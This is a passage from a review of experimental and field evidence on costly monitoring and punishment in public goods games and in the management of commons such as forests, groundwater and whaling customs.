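When the price rose fivefold, participants bought about half as much monitoring, so they spent more on it in total. Almost nobody bought a single unit at either price, although one unit would often have been the sensible choice. Nicklisch and colleagues calculate what an enforcer would buy if the only aim were to deter one selfish member as cheaply as possible. With no units, half the reports would be wrong, and the enforcer would spend about 2.1 tokens a period punishing someone who had contributed. With one unit, a quarter would be wrong and the enforcer would spend about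 0.7 tokens. With two, the reports would be perfect and the enforcer would spend nothing. The first unit therefore saves 1.4 tokens and the second 0.7, so at a price of 1 the enforcer should buy exactly one.

Buying all or nothing is consistent with a dislike of punishing the wrong person, which would make the second unit of monitoring worth as much as the first. Only 14% of participants who bought no monitoring punished anyone in the same period, compared with 45% of those who had monitored.

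The price of monitoring mattered most when purchases were public. Contributions fell from 15.30 to 9.35 tokens as monitoring became more expensive, while the fall from 14.73 to 12.72 with private purchases was not significant. When purchases were public, each one-unit increase in the other members' average purchase was associated with about 1.4 more tokens contributed in the same period. Participants seem to have treated a purchase as a warning and no purchase as a sign that they could safely defect, much as the trust-based defector does in the model of Han and colleagues. When purchases are private, a high price still leaves potential defectors unsure whether anyone is watching.

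However, the groups with expensive public monitoring did not earn the least. They contributed less than the groups with expensive private monitoring but spent half as much on punishment, and each token spent on punishment costs the group 4 tokens.

Public purchases also provide some evidence that people punish those who do not monitor, which Hauert and colleagues found lacking in 2007. Among members who contributed the same amount, each unit of monitoring bought was associated with about 0.14 fewer punishment points received. Each point took away 3 tokens, so a unit saved its buyer about 0.43 tokens. In the one-shot theory, monitors can hold off plain cooperators only if the fine for not monitoring is larger than the monitoring cost. By this estimate, it was larger at the low price of 0.2 but not at the high price of 1. However, the estimate averages over both prices, and buyers may have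 escaped punishment for other reasons.

The monitoring might not have lasted beyond 20 periods. Between the first and second half of the game, punishment fell by 50% and monitoring by 27%. Participants evidently kept paying for some information after they had less need to punish. Within groups, members who monitored more tended to earn less, as the dominance argument predicts. But groups that always monitored fully realized about 44 percentage points more of the possible gain than groups that never did. Part of that difference may be due to which people happened to be in each group.

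### Optional and compulsory fees

A group can also make everyone pay for monitoring. Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà (2023), in *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment*, build on an experiment by DeAngelo and Gee (2020), in which monitoring always had a cost and sometimes failed. DeAngelo and Gee compared monitoring by the whole group with monitoring in which each member watched only the neighbour to her right. The two worked equally well when the experimenters imposed them. When groups had to agree almost unanimously to adopt one, neighbour monitoring did better than group monitoring, and nearly as well as when it was imposed.

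Goeschl and colleagues had 932 online participants play five rounds in groups of four. Each could contribute up to 10 tokens, and anything below 8 counted as too little. Members who paid a fee of 1 token could see the results of monitoring, which revealed each contribution with probability two thirds. The fee was optional in some groups and mandatory in others. Members caught contributing too little could lose up to 6 tokens, under one of three rules.

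- Low contributors decided for themselves whether to give up the 6 tokens.
- Each member who had paid the fee could take 2 tokens from a low contributor, at no further cost.
- Low contributors lost all 6 tokens automatically, provided that at least one member had paid the fee.

| Who punishes | Members paying an optional fee | Contribution, optional fee | Contribution, compulsory fee | Earnings, optional fee | Earnings, compulsory fee |
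|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contributors themselves | 46% | 6.79 | 6.51 | 20.21 | 19.58 |
| Other members | 64% | 6.95 | 7.24 | 19.91 | 19.71 |
| Automatic rule | 50% | 7.92 | 7.81 | 20.44 | 19.82 |

In groups without monitoring, members contributed 6.57 tokens on average. Automatic punishment raised this to nearly 8 under either kind of fee, and making the fee compulsory did not significantly change contributions under any of the three rules. Monitoring without a credible punishment did not raise contributions.

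An optional fee worked so well with automatic punishment because a single payer was enough. If each of four members independently pays half the time, at least one pays in about 94% of rounds, at half the cost of a compulsory fee. This case is unusually favourable to voluntary monitoring, since a villager who patrols a forest alone does not see all of it.

Across all three rules, members earned 0.49 tokens a round less when the fee was compulsory, close to the 0.47 or so that members with an optional fee saved by not always paying it. The comparison with unmonitored groups, who earned 19.48, is less informative because monitored groups received an extra token to cover the fee and unmonitored groups apparently did not. Groups that relied on self-punishment with an optional fee earned 0.73 more than unmonitored groups, but about 0.54 of that was fee money they had kept.

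Members were most willing to pay when paying let them punish others themselves, although the fee had more effect under the automatic rule. Some probably valued the punishing itself. Under the automatic rule, they could also let somebody else pay the fee, as second-order free riders do.

### The price of a fine

Other experimenters kept information free and varied how effective punishment was. According to Ambrus and Greiner, Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) ran ten-round games in which a punisher who spent 1 token could take 1, 2, 3 or 4 from the target. Egas and Riedl (2008) used groups whose members never met twice. Punishers had to spend 3 tokens to take 1 in some sessions, and in others could take 1 or 3 for each token spent. Page and colleagues report that in Nikiforakis and Normann's games, contributions held up better, and tended to rise, the more each token of punishment took from its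 target.

In the one-shot theory, the critical temptation depends on the fine β but not on the punishment cost γ, so this is roughly the expected direction. However, a change in the ratio can alter both the fine and the cost of imposing it. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, kept the fine constant and varied only the cost.

Two experiments also followed behaviour across laboratory "generations", in which ten students played ten rounds and the next ten took their place. In the first experiment, with 720 students, each generation left written advice for the next. In the second, with 830, some students came back to play again. Players could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the total and shared it equally. Everyone earned 50 cents if all contributed fully, and a lone defector earned 90. Each player who chose to punish took 10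 cents from everyone who contributed too little, so four punishers were enough to cancel the gain from defecting.

Punishing cost 0, 1, 2 or 5 cents a round. Players chose whether to punish when they chose their contribution, before seeing what others had given, and they paid even if nobody defected. The fee is therefore a monitoring cost ε, like the fee to a punishment fund, although Baum and Richerson call it the cost of punishing. Each player earns 50 cents under full cooperation, so the three positive costs are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 when scaled to R = 1.

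In the last three generations at each price, an average of 8.2 players out of ten punished when punishing was free, 4.2 at 1 cent, 1.0 at 2 cents and 2.6 at 5 cents. At 1 cent, the number of punishers first fell in all four series of generations, then rose back to about the four needed. At 2 and 5 cents, it never settled at that level. Contributions remained fairly high at 2 cents, but in the second experiment they were relatively low after nine generations at 5 cents.

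These costs are far too small to make defecting attractive in a group of enforcers. If all the others punished, a defector would gain 40 cents and lose 90, so even a cost of 50 cents would not make defecting profitable. Instead, players became less willing to punish. A player gains by punishing only if her fine is the one that deters a defector, which is worth 10 cents to her, her share of the contribution. Her fine is decisive only when exactly three of the nine others punish, and the chance of that is at most about 27%. A self-interested player would therefore pay no more than about 2.7 cents for the chance to deter one defector. This rough limit lies between the costs at which contributions held up and the one at which they fell, although punishing was already rare at 2 cents.

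The evidence comes from only three or four series of generations at each positive cost, and Baum and Richerson ran no significance tests. More people punished at 5 cents than at 2, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the results. The players also wrote messages that the experimenter read aloud in every round, and earlier work by Baum and colleagues found that such messages raise contributions even without punishment.

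### Punishing on false information

Punishers do more harm when they cannot be sure who defected. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, found that when information was slightly unreliable, average earnings first fell and then rose as punishment became more severe. Their 339 participants played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 points or contributed them, and a contribution returned 10 points to each group member. The equivalent b is 2.0, as in the groups of four.

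In half the groups, players saw what the others had done. In the rest, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing in the record as a defector, while real defectors always appeared as defectors. Depending on the group, players either could not punish, could take 3 points from a target for each point they spent, or could take 6. The 3-point fines, unlike the 6-point ones, could not exceed what the target had earned in that round.

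| Points taken per point spent | Contribution, true records | Earnings, true records | Contribution, 10% false | Earnings, 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| 3 | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| 6 | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

With true records, stronger punishment raised both contributions and earnings. With false ones, ordinary 1:3 punishment raised contributions but left players about 3 points a round worse off than with no punishment. Strong punishment returned earnings to roughly the no-punishment level. The evidence for the drop in earnings is weaker than the evidence for the recovery. In Ambrus and Greiner's test on group averages, earnings under ordinary punishment did not differ significantly from earnings without punishment (p = 0.32), but did differ significantly from earnings under strong punishment (p = 0.03).

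When records can be false, the cost of punishment acts somewhat like a monitoring cost. Even if all three players contribute in every round, at least one will appear to have defected in 27% of rounds. Punishers then either pay to fine innocent people or leave some apparent defectors unpunished. With strong punishment and false records, players contributed enough to earn about 8 points more than their endowment, but lost about 4.5 of those points to fines and the cost of imposing them.

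Much of this loss is avoidable in theory. To deter a player who gains 10 points by defecting, a fine has to be about 11 points, because contributors are sometimes fined by mistake. If everyone cooperated, each player would lose about 1.1 points a round to wrongful fines and spend another 0.2 to 0.4 imposing them. Real players punished more than that and more erratically. Contributors who were wrongly fined were less likely to contribute in the next round. Fines also did less to change defectors' behaviour when the records were unreliable, perhaps because defectors expected to be fined whatever they did.

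The size of the fine can be uncertain too. In *The cost of noise* (2021), 320 participants from 41 countries played in groups of four, with new partners in every round. In the control groups, one unit of punishment took 3 from the target. In the others, it took a random amount averaging 3, from a range as narrow as 2 to 4 or as wide as 0 to 6. Random fines did not sustain cooperation, although they were no smaller on average. A model that includes only the expected fine would not predict this effect.

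### Choosing who punishes

Sigmund and colleagues' theory predicts that people will choose pool punishment over peer punishment if the fund also fines cooperators who do not pay into it. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested this on groups of five in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*. Each player could stay out and receive a fixed €0.40 a round, or join a public goods game with a contribution of €0.50 and a synergy factor of 3.1. Peer punishers paid €0.50 to fine a defector €1 after seeing the contributions. Pool punishers paid €0.50 in advance to a fund, which participants knew as the "police", and each payment cost every defector €1. After ten rounds, the rules changed so that cooperators who did not punish faced the same fines as defectors.

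In the eight groups that could choose between the two systems, the rule change reduced peer punishment almost to zero. Pool punishers then made up the majority in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. The players earned much less as a result. Traulsen and colleagues put average earnings at up to €0.79 a round, but at about €0.51 where the fund also fined non-payers. Full cooperation without punishment would have yielded €1.05, and the fund's fee alone would have reduced that to €0.55.

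The result also agrees with the theory on when such a fund can survive. Members should prefer it to staying out only if the fee is less than €1.05 − €0.40 = €0.65, and it was €0.50. Traulsen and colleagues did not raise the fee, so they did not test whether players would abandon the fund above €0.65. The theory also predicted that peer punishers would become the majority when they had no competition, which did not happen, and that before the change of rules players would use peer punishment more than the fund, when in fact they used the fund slightly more. One reason is that a willingness to punish individuals is invisible when nobody defects, so many peer punishers may have looked like plain cooperators.

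The quality of information also affects which system people choose. Nicklisch and colleagues report earlier experiments in which groups preferred to punish individually when they could see contributions perfectly, and preferred a central authority when they could not. In a related experiment, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) found a similar result when information was poor, but the two systems were about equally popular when it was good. Costly or unreliable watching may be one reason communities hand enforcement to specialists.

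Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that requiring a majority vote to punish led to more cooperation and higher earnings than letting individuals punish, whether information was perfect or unreliable. The vote worked mainly by restraining antisocial punishment. In the experiment at Brown, charging for information had a similar effect by keeping low contributors from punishing high ones.

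Rewards avoid the harm that mistaken fines do. In *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* (2025), Pan, Li and colleagues compared rewards from a central authority with rewards from other members when contributions were not fully visible. The authority generally produced the most cooperation, and participants strongly preferred it, but rewards from other members were the most economically efficient.

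### What the designs hold fixed

None of these experiments varied the temptation at each of several monitoring costs to find the critical value at which cooperation breaks down. The next table lists what each experiment varied. The return is the amount each member receives from one token contributed.

| Experiment | Group size | Return | Equivalent b | Cost of watching or of a standing fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
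| Page and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 or 1, with the price of punishing changing too |
| Nicklisch and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 or 1 per unit of accuracy |
| Goeschl and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1, optional or compulsory |
| Ambrus and Greiner (2012) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | None |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 5 | 0.62 | 1.2 | Fund fee of €0.50 |
| Baum and Richerson | 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0, 1, 2 or 5 cents |
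| Alsobay and colleagues | 2 to 20 | 0.06 to 0.7 | Varies | None |

The last experiment, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), is by far the largest. It varied 14 features of the game at once, including the return from the public good and the cost and strength of punishment, in 360 versions played by a total of 7,100 participants. Half the versions allowed punishment, and each of these was paired with an otherwise identical version that did not. The 14 features did not include a fee for observing others.

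In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but groups realized 63% of the possible gain, down from 71% without punishment. Punishment cut the realized gain by 44% in some versions of the game and raised it by 43% in others. Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict earnings under punishment in games left out of its training. The predictions relied by far the most on whether players could chat, and least on the cost and impact of punishment. A higher return made punishment work better in all kinds of game, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions much.

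This makes it risky to generalize from experiments that vary one price in a single game. It would also be wrong to conclude that temptation and cost are unimportant, because the analysis examined how punishment changes earnings, not where cooperation collapses. In the first wave, only one group played each version and 14 features varied between versions, so the data do not show how contributions fall as the return declines with everything else held constant. Alsobay and colleagues also suggest that the weak result for punishment cost could be an artefact of the statistical model.

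The experiments with a fixed return therefore show only what happens at one level of temptation. Cooperation fell when watching became more expensive in Hamburg, at least where purchases were public, and when standing ready to punish cost 5 cents instead of 1 or 2. In Goeschl and colleagues' game, making everyone pay had no detectable effect on contributions. At another level of temptation, the same costs might make no difference or end cooperation completely.

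The game of Goeschl and colleagues also shows why a threshold would be hard to see in human groups. Contributing 8 tokens instead of none costs a player 4.8, while the expected fine is at most 4, so selfish players would contribute nothing. The fine would just offset the cost of contributing if the return were 0.5 instead of 0.4, which corresponds to a b of 1.5. Players faced a b of 2.0 and still contributed nearly 8 tokens under automatic punishment and more than 6 with no enforcement. Over five rounds, habits and goodwill can sustain cooperation well past the temptation at which theory predicts collapse. An experiment to find the critical temptation would need to test each monitoring cost at several returns, over enough rounds for the initial goodwill to wear off.

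## Field evidence on watching and being watched

A laboratory game ends within an hour or two, while a village may have to guard its forest for decades. Field studies can show whether people keep monitoring for that long at a cost to themselves, and whether the forest benefits. But researchers don't set the temptation to defect or the monitoring cost in the field, and they can rarely measure either.

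### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

In Ethiopia's Bale Mountains, groups of up to 30 households have exclusive use of forest blocks of up to 360 hectares. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* (Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme, which is apparently the one Rustagi studied. Members get about a quarter of their income from the forest. In return, they must protect it from illegal cutting, and the government takes a block back if the group cuts over 10% more than it agreed to. Every member must patrol, and 91% of groups have rules about patrolling.

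Rustagi measured how inclined members were to cooperate by having them play an anonymous, one-shot public goods game. They stated how much they would contribute for each amount others might contribute. Roughly a third of the participants gave more when others gave more, and these counted as conditional cooperators. Rustagi then compared these results with the time members reported spending on patrol and with the number of young trees per hectare.

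Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more young trees. Conditional cooperators also patrolled more than free riders, and Rustagi concludes that costly monitoring is a key way they enforce cooperation.

These patrols have lasted even though the dominance argument implies they should have died out. One probable reason is that a group that requires patrols can penalise members who skip them. Still, Kahsay and colleagues report concerns about free riding on patrols.

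The correlation doesn't establish that patrols made the forests better. Patrolling is more worthwhile where the forest is worth more, so good forests may lead to patrols. Members of successful groups may also have learned to expect cooperation, and so behaved differently in the game. In a later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi found that groups with both formal rules and cooperative values had the best forests. That study accounts for groups not having formed at random, so it is stronger evidence than the original correlation.

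Unpaid monitoring is much rarer in some other places. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) surveyed 110 Ugandan villages with rights over a shared forest. In three quarters of the villages, someone monitored the forest at least weekly, but this was mostly an outsider. Only 8% of villages reported that residents volunteered to monitor. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons*, an analysis of 177 forest user groups, suggests that groups are most likely to organise their own monitoring where they also wrote the rules.

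### Paying villagers to monitor

Researchers can separate the effect of monitoring from that of a good forest or a cooperative community by introducing monitoring in randomly chosen places and not in others. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues did this in six countries in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, with 400 communities assigned to monitoring and 347 without it. According to Purohit's policy brief of the same title, the programmes trained local monitors and paid them to report monthly or quarterly for at least a year. Organisers then shared the findings with residents and, in most countries, with whoever managed the resource.

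| Country | Resource | Communities with monitoring | Communities without | Effect on the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 | Unclear, as few communities kept monitoring |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 | Less pollution |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 | Slightly less pumping, slightly cleaner water |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 | None found |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 | Probably less forest loss |
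| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 | None overall, more loss in unmonitored areas |

Taking the six trials together, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised users' satisfaction and knowledge, all by modest amounts. The reductions were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource.

These trials test whether monitoring helps, not whether people will do it at their own expense, because the programmes paid the monitors. The temptation to leave that expense to others passes to the programmes' funders. In five of the countries, at least 80% of communities monitored in every quarter of the year. In Brazil, uptake started low and then fell, despite the payments. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links this to physical barriers and the difficulty of coordinating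 leaders and residents, which paying the monitors doesn't address.

The Peruvian trial shows how technology can make monitoring easier. The communities' land averaged about 65 square kilometres, so a patrol could easily miss a new clearing. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes how three paid monitors in each participating community received monthly satellite alerts showing where forest had been lost. In the first year, communities with monitors lost 8.4 hectares less forest than the others, a reduction of about half. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more. In the second year the difference was only 3.3 hectares, and the interval again included zero. The first-year reduction was concentrated in the half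 of communities at greater risk, where those with monitors lost an estimated 22 hectares less than those without.

Monitored communities got both alerts and payments, so the trial can't separate their effects. The paid patrols also replaced unpaid ones that had suffered from free riding, and residents became less willing to join collective efforts to protect the forest. If the payments stopped, these communities might have less monitoring than before the programme.

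In Uganda, six paid monitors per village recorded forest use each month along fixed paths and presented the results at village meetings. Eisenbarth and colleagues found no effect on overall forest use. Near the monitored paths, satellite images showed half as much forest loss as in the comparison villages, or about 450 square metres less per village. In nearby areas that the monitors visited less often or not at all, villages with monitors lost an extra 12,600 square metres.

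Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute at least part of this extra loss to villagers who moved their cutting elsewhere for fear of sanctions. Simple displacement can't explain all of it, because the extra loss was 28 times the saving. The models in earlier sections leave out displacement, since their defectors have no unwatched place to go. To prevent it, a village would have to patrol more of the forest, so deterring cheating costs more than monitoring one area.

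Watching also does little if residents don't want to use less of the resource. Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021) report in *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia* that monitoring made forest management more inclusive but did not reduce forest use, because households did not favour more conservation. They suggest that conservation probably requires paying people to use the forest less. *Cooperation in the Commons* reports that a four-year programme in Namibia supporting shared management of grazing land improved eight of thirteen measures of social outcomes and behaviour, but had no effect on the land or made it worse. One likely reason is that communities could not keep out herds whose owners had not joined.

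### Who watches the leaders

The theory of punishment funds does not explain what would keep fund managers honest. Kahsay and colleagues studied this question in Ethiopian forest user groups, whose leaders organise the patrols but sometimes sell forest products on the side or divert group income. They randomly assigned groups to one of three kinds of monitoring or to a comparison group.

In one version, members learned to monitor the forest and their leader's performance, and could vote out a poor leader by secret ballot. In the other two, government officials monitored the groups more closely and either removed the worst leaders or rewarded the best with a solar panel worth $60.

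Monitoring by officials improved the forest, but monitoring by members had no effect. Leaders worked harder when officials watched them, and members then put in more effort too. Kahsay and colleagues think officials helped the groups overcome local imbalances of power. This is plausible, since a member who votes against a powerful neighbour has to go on living beside him. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) gave forest group leaders the chance to punish others in an experiment, and found worse forests in groups whose leaders punished indiscriminately.

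In the Chinese trial, Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021) likewise credited the fall in pollution to citizens' monitoring, which supported government action. Both results suggest that villagers' information is more useful when someone with authority acts on it. They also mean that the state bears part of the monitoring cost, and the villagers' payoffs would not include that part.

### Rules that make watching cheap

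Many long-lived commons share the resource in a way that avoids most of the cost of monitoring. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom describes irrigation systems in which farmers draw water in turn. A farmer near the end of his turn would like to go on a little longer, and the next would like to start a little early. Both are at the canal anyway, so watching each other takes almost no extra effort and keeps both from cheating. Theft is also rarer in the irrigation game when monitoring takes less effort.

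Ostrom found the same principle among fishers at Alanya in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing sites and then rotated among them on a fixed schedule. Anyone who took a good site out of turn would run into the fisher assigned to it that day, who had good reason to object. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official fined people who grazed too many cows and kept half of each fine. In the inspection game, rewarding the inspector this way lowers the offence rate.

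Alpine villages have also made watching easier by fixing when trees may be cut. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* describes commons where households may cut an agreed number of trees only at a set time, after which the village divides the wood into roughly equal stacks and allocates them at random. Anyone who hears an axe at another time knows that the rule is being broken, without having to count stumps or know each household's allowance.

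These cases show that people can keep monitoring costs low, but not how often they do. Ostrom chose cases she could learn from, including some failures, so they are not a random sample. Commons with high monitoring costs may also have collapsed before anyone could study them.

### Being watched by neighbours

Pereda's vigilance model assumes that watchers lower an agent's temptation, and that the gain from defecting vanishes if all its neighbours watch. Field experiments can at least test whether people cooperate more when others can see what they do.

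Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, worked with a Californian utility that wanted customers to let it reduce their air conditioning at times of peak demand. Taking part helps prevent blackouts for everybody, including those who don't join. Residents signed up on sheets near their mailboxes, using their name and flat number in some places and only a code in others. Sign-ups tripled when neighbours could see who had joined, an effect more than four times that of a $25 payment, though most residents still did not join.

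The neighbours in this experiment had almost no monitoring cost because, like the farmers at the canal, they were already there and could read the sheet while collecting their post.

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports a voting experiment that varied how much people felt watched. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, the researchers sent letters to some of about 180,000 households. Turnout was 29.7% among households that got no letter, 32.2% among those told that researchers were studying whether they voted, and 34.5% among those shown their own household's voting record. It was 37.8% among those also shown their neighbours' records and promised that everyone would get an update after the election.

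The increase fits the idea that more watchers mean more pressure, though the letters also differed in tone. Even the strongest letter persuaded only about one in nine of those who would otherwise have stayed home.

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects and found a small average correlation, 0.14, between being observed and cooperative or generous behaviour. Observability therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Effects were larger in repeated games than in single ones, in social dilemmas than in bargaining, and when observers were really present than when people merely felt watched. All three conditions hold in Pereda's model. However, effects were also larger in the laboratory than in the field.

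None of these studies measured temptation, and the people who change their behaviour may be those who were already close to cooperating. A watched person may still gain a lot by defecting. The direction of the model's assumption has good support, but there is little evidence that enough watchers remove the gain completely. If they remove only part of it, cooperation would break down at a lower temptation than in the simulations, even before counting the cost of watching.

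### Pictures of eyes

If pictures of eyes worked as well as real observers, a community would not need to spend resources on monitoring. The idea became popular after an experiment in a university coffee room, where staff paid for drinks by putting money in an honesty box. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006, *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*) put a picture above the price list, alternating weekly between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

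Later evidence is mostly less favourable. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reports two meta-analyses, which found that these cues increased neither how much people give nor how likely they are to give anything.

Pictures of eyes may discourage bad behaviour more than they encourage giving. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) combined 15 experiments on behaviour such as littering and theft, and found that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of such behaviour by about 35%. Overcutting a forest is arguably closer to theft than to a refusal to give. But 15 experiments are a small basis for such a large effect, and researchers may have been less likely to publish experiments that found nothing.

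A reduction in one place can also come with an increase in another. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) put up signs with staring eyes and a warning to thieves at three bicycle parking areas on a university campus. Over the following year, thefts fell by 62% at those areas and rose by 65% elsewhere on campus. As in the Ugandan forests, the offenders seem to have moved to where they felt nobody was watching.

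People who see pictures of eyes every day may learn that the pictures never lead to anyone being reported, in which case the effect would wear off unless somebody sometimes really watched. The pictures' failure to raise generosity is therefore weak evidence about real watchers, who can remember a name or impose a fine.

### The Yamana and their whales

Pereda's model is based on a historical case that researchers have studied mainly by simulation. Much of what is known about Yamana customs comes from missionaries and from the ethnographer Martin Gusinde, who worked in Tierra del Fuego between 1918 and 1924, when few Yamana remained. Their accounts can support the claim that the Yamana had a rule about announcing a beached whale. They are much weaker evidence of how often families obeyed it, because a whale that a family successfully hid would have gone unrecorded.

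Santos, Pereda and colleagues showed in a simulation that mutual vigilance could have sustained the rule, but a simulation built to include vigilance can't show that vigilance actually did so. Families may have had little temptation to hide a whale, since a single family could use only part of the carcass before it spoiled. Families who announced a find could also expect others to do the same for them later, so reciprocity might have been enough without much watching.

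The case provides even less evidence about the cost of vigilance, because vigilance had no extra cost in the simulation. The Yamana may also have been able to watch each other with little effort, as they travelled by canoe along the coasts where whales came ashore. If so, their case does not show that cooperation can survive a heavy monitoring cost.
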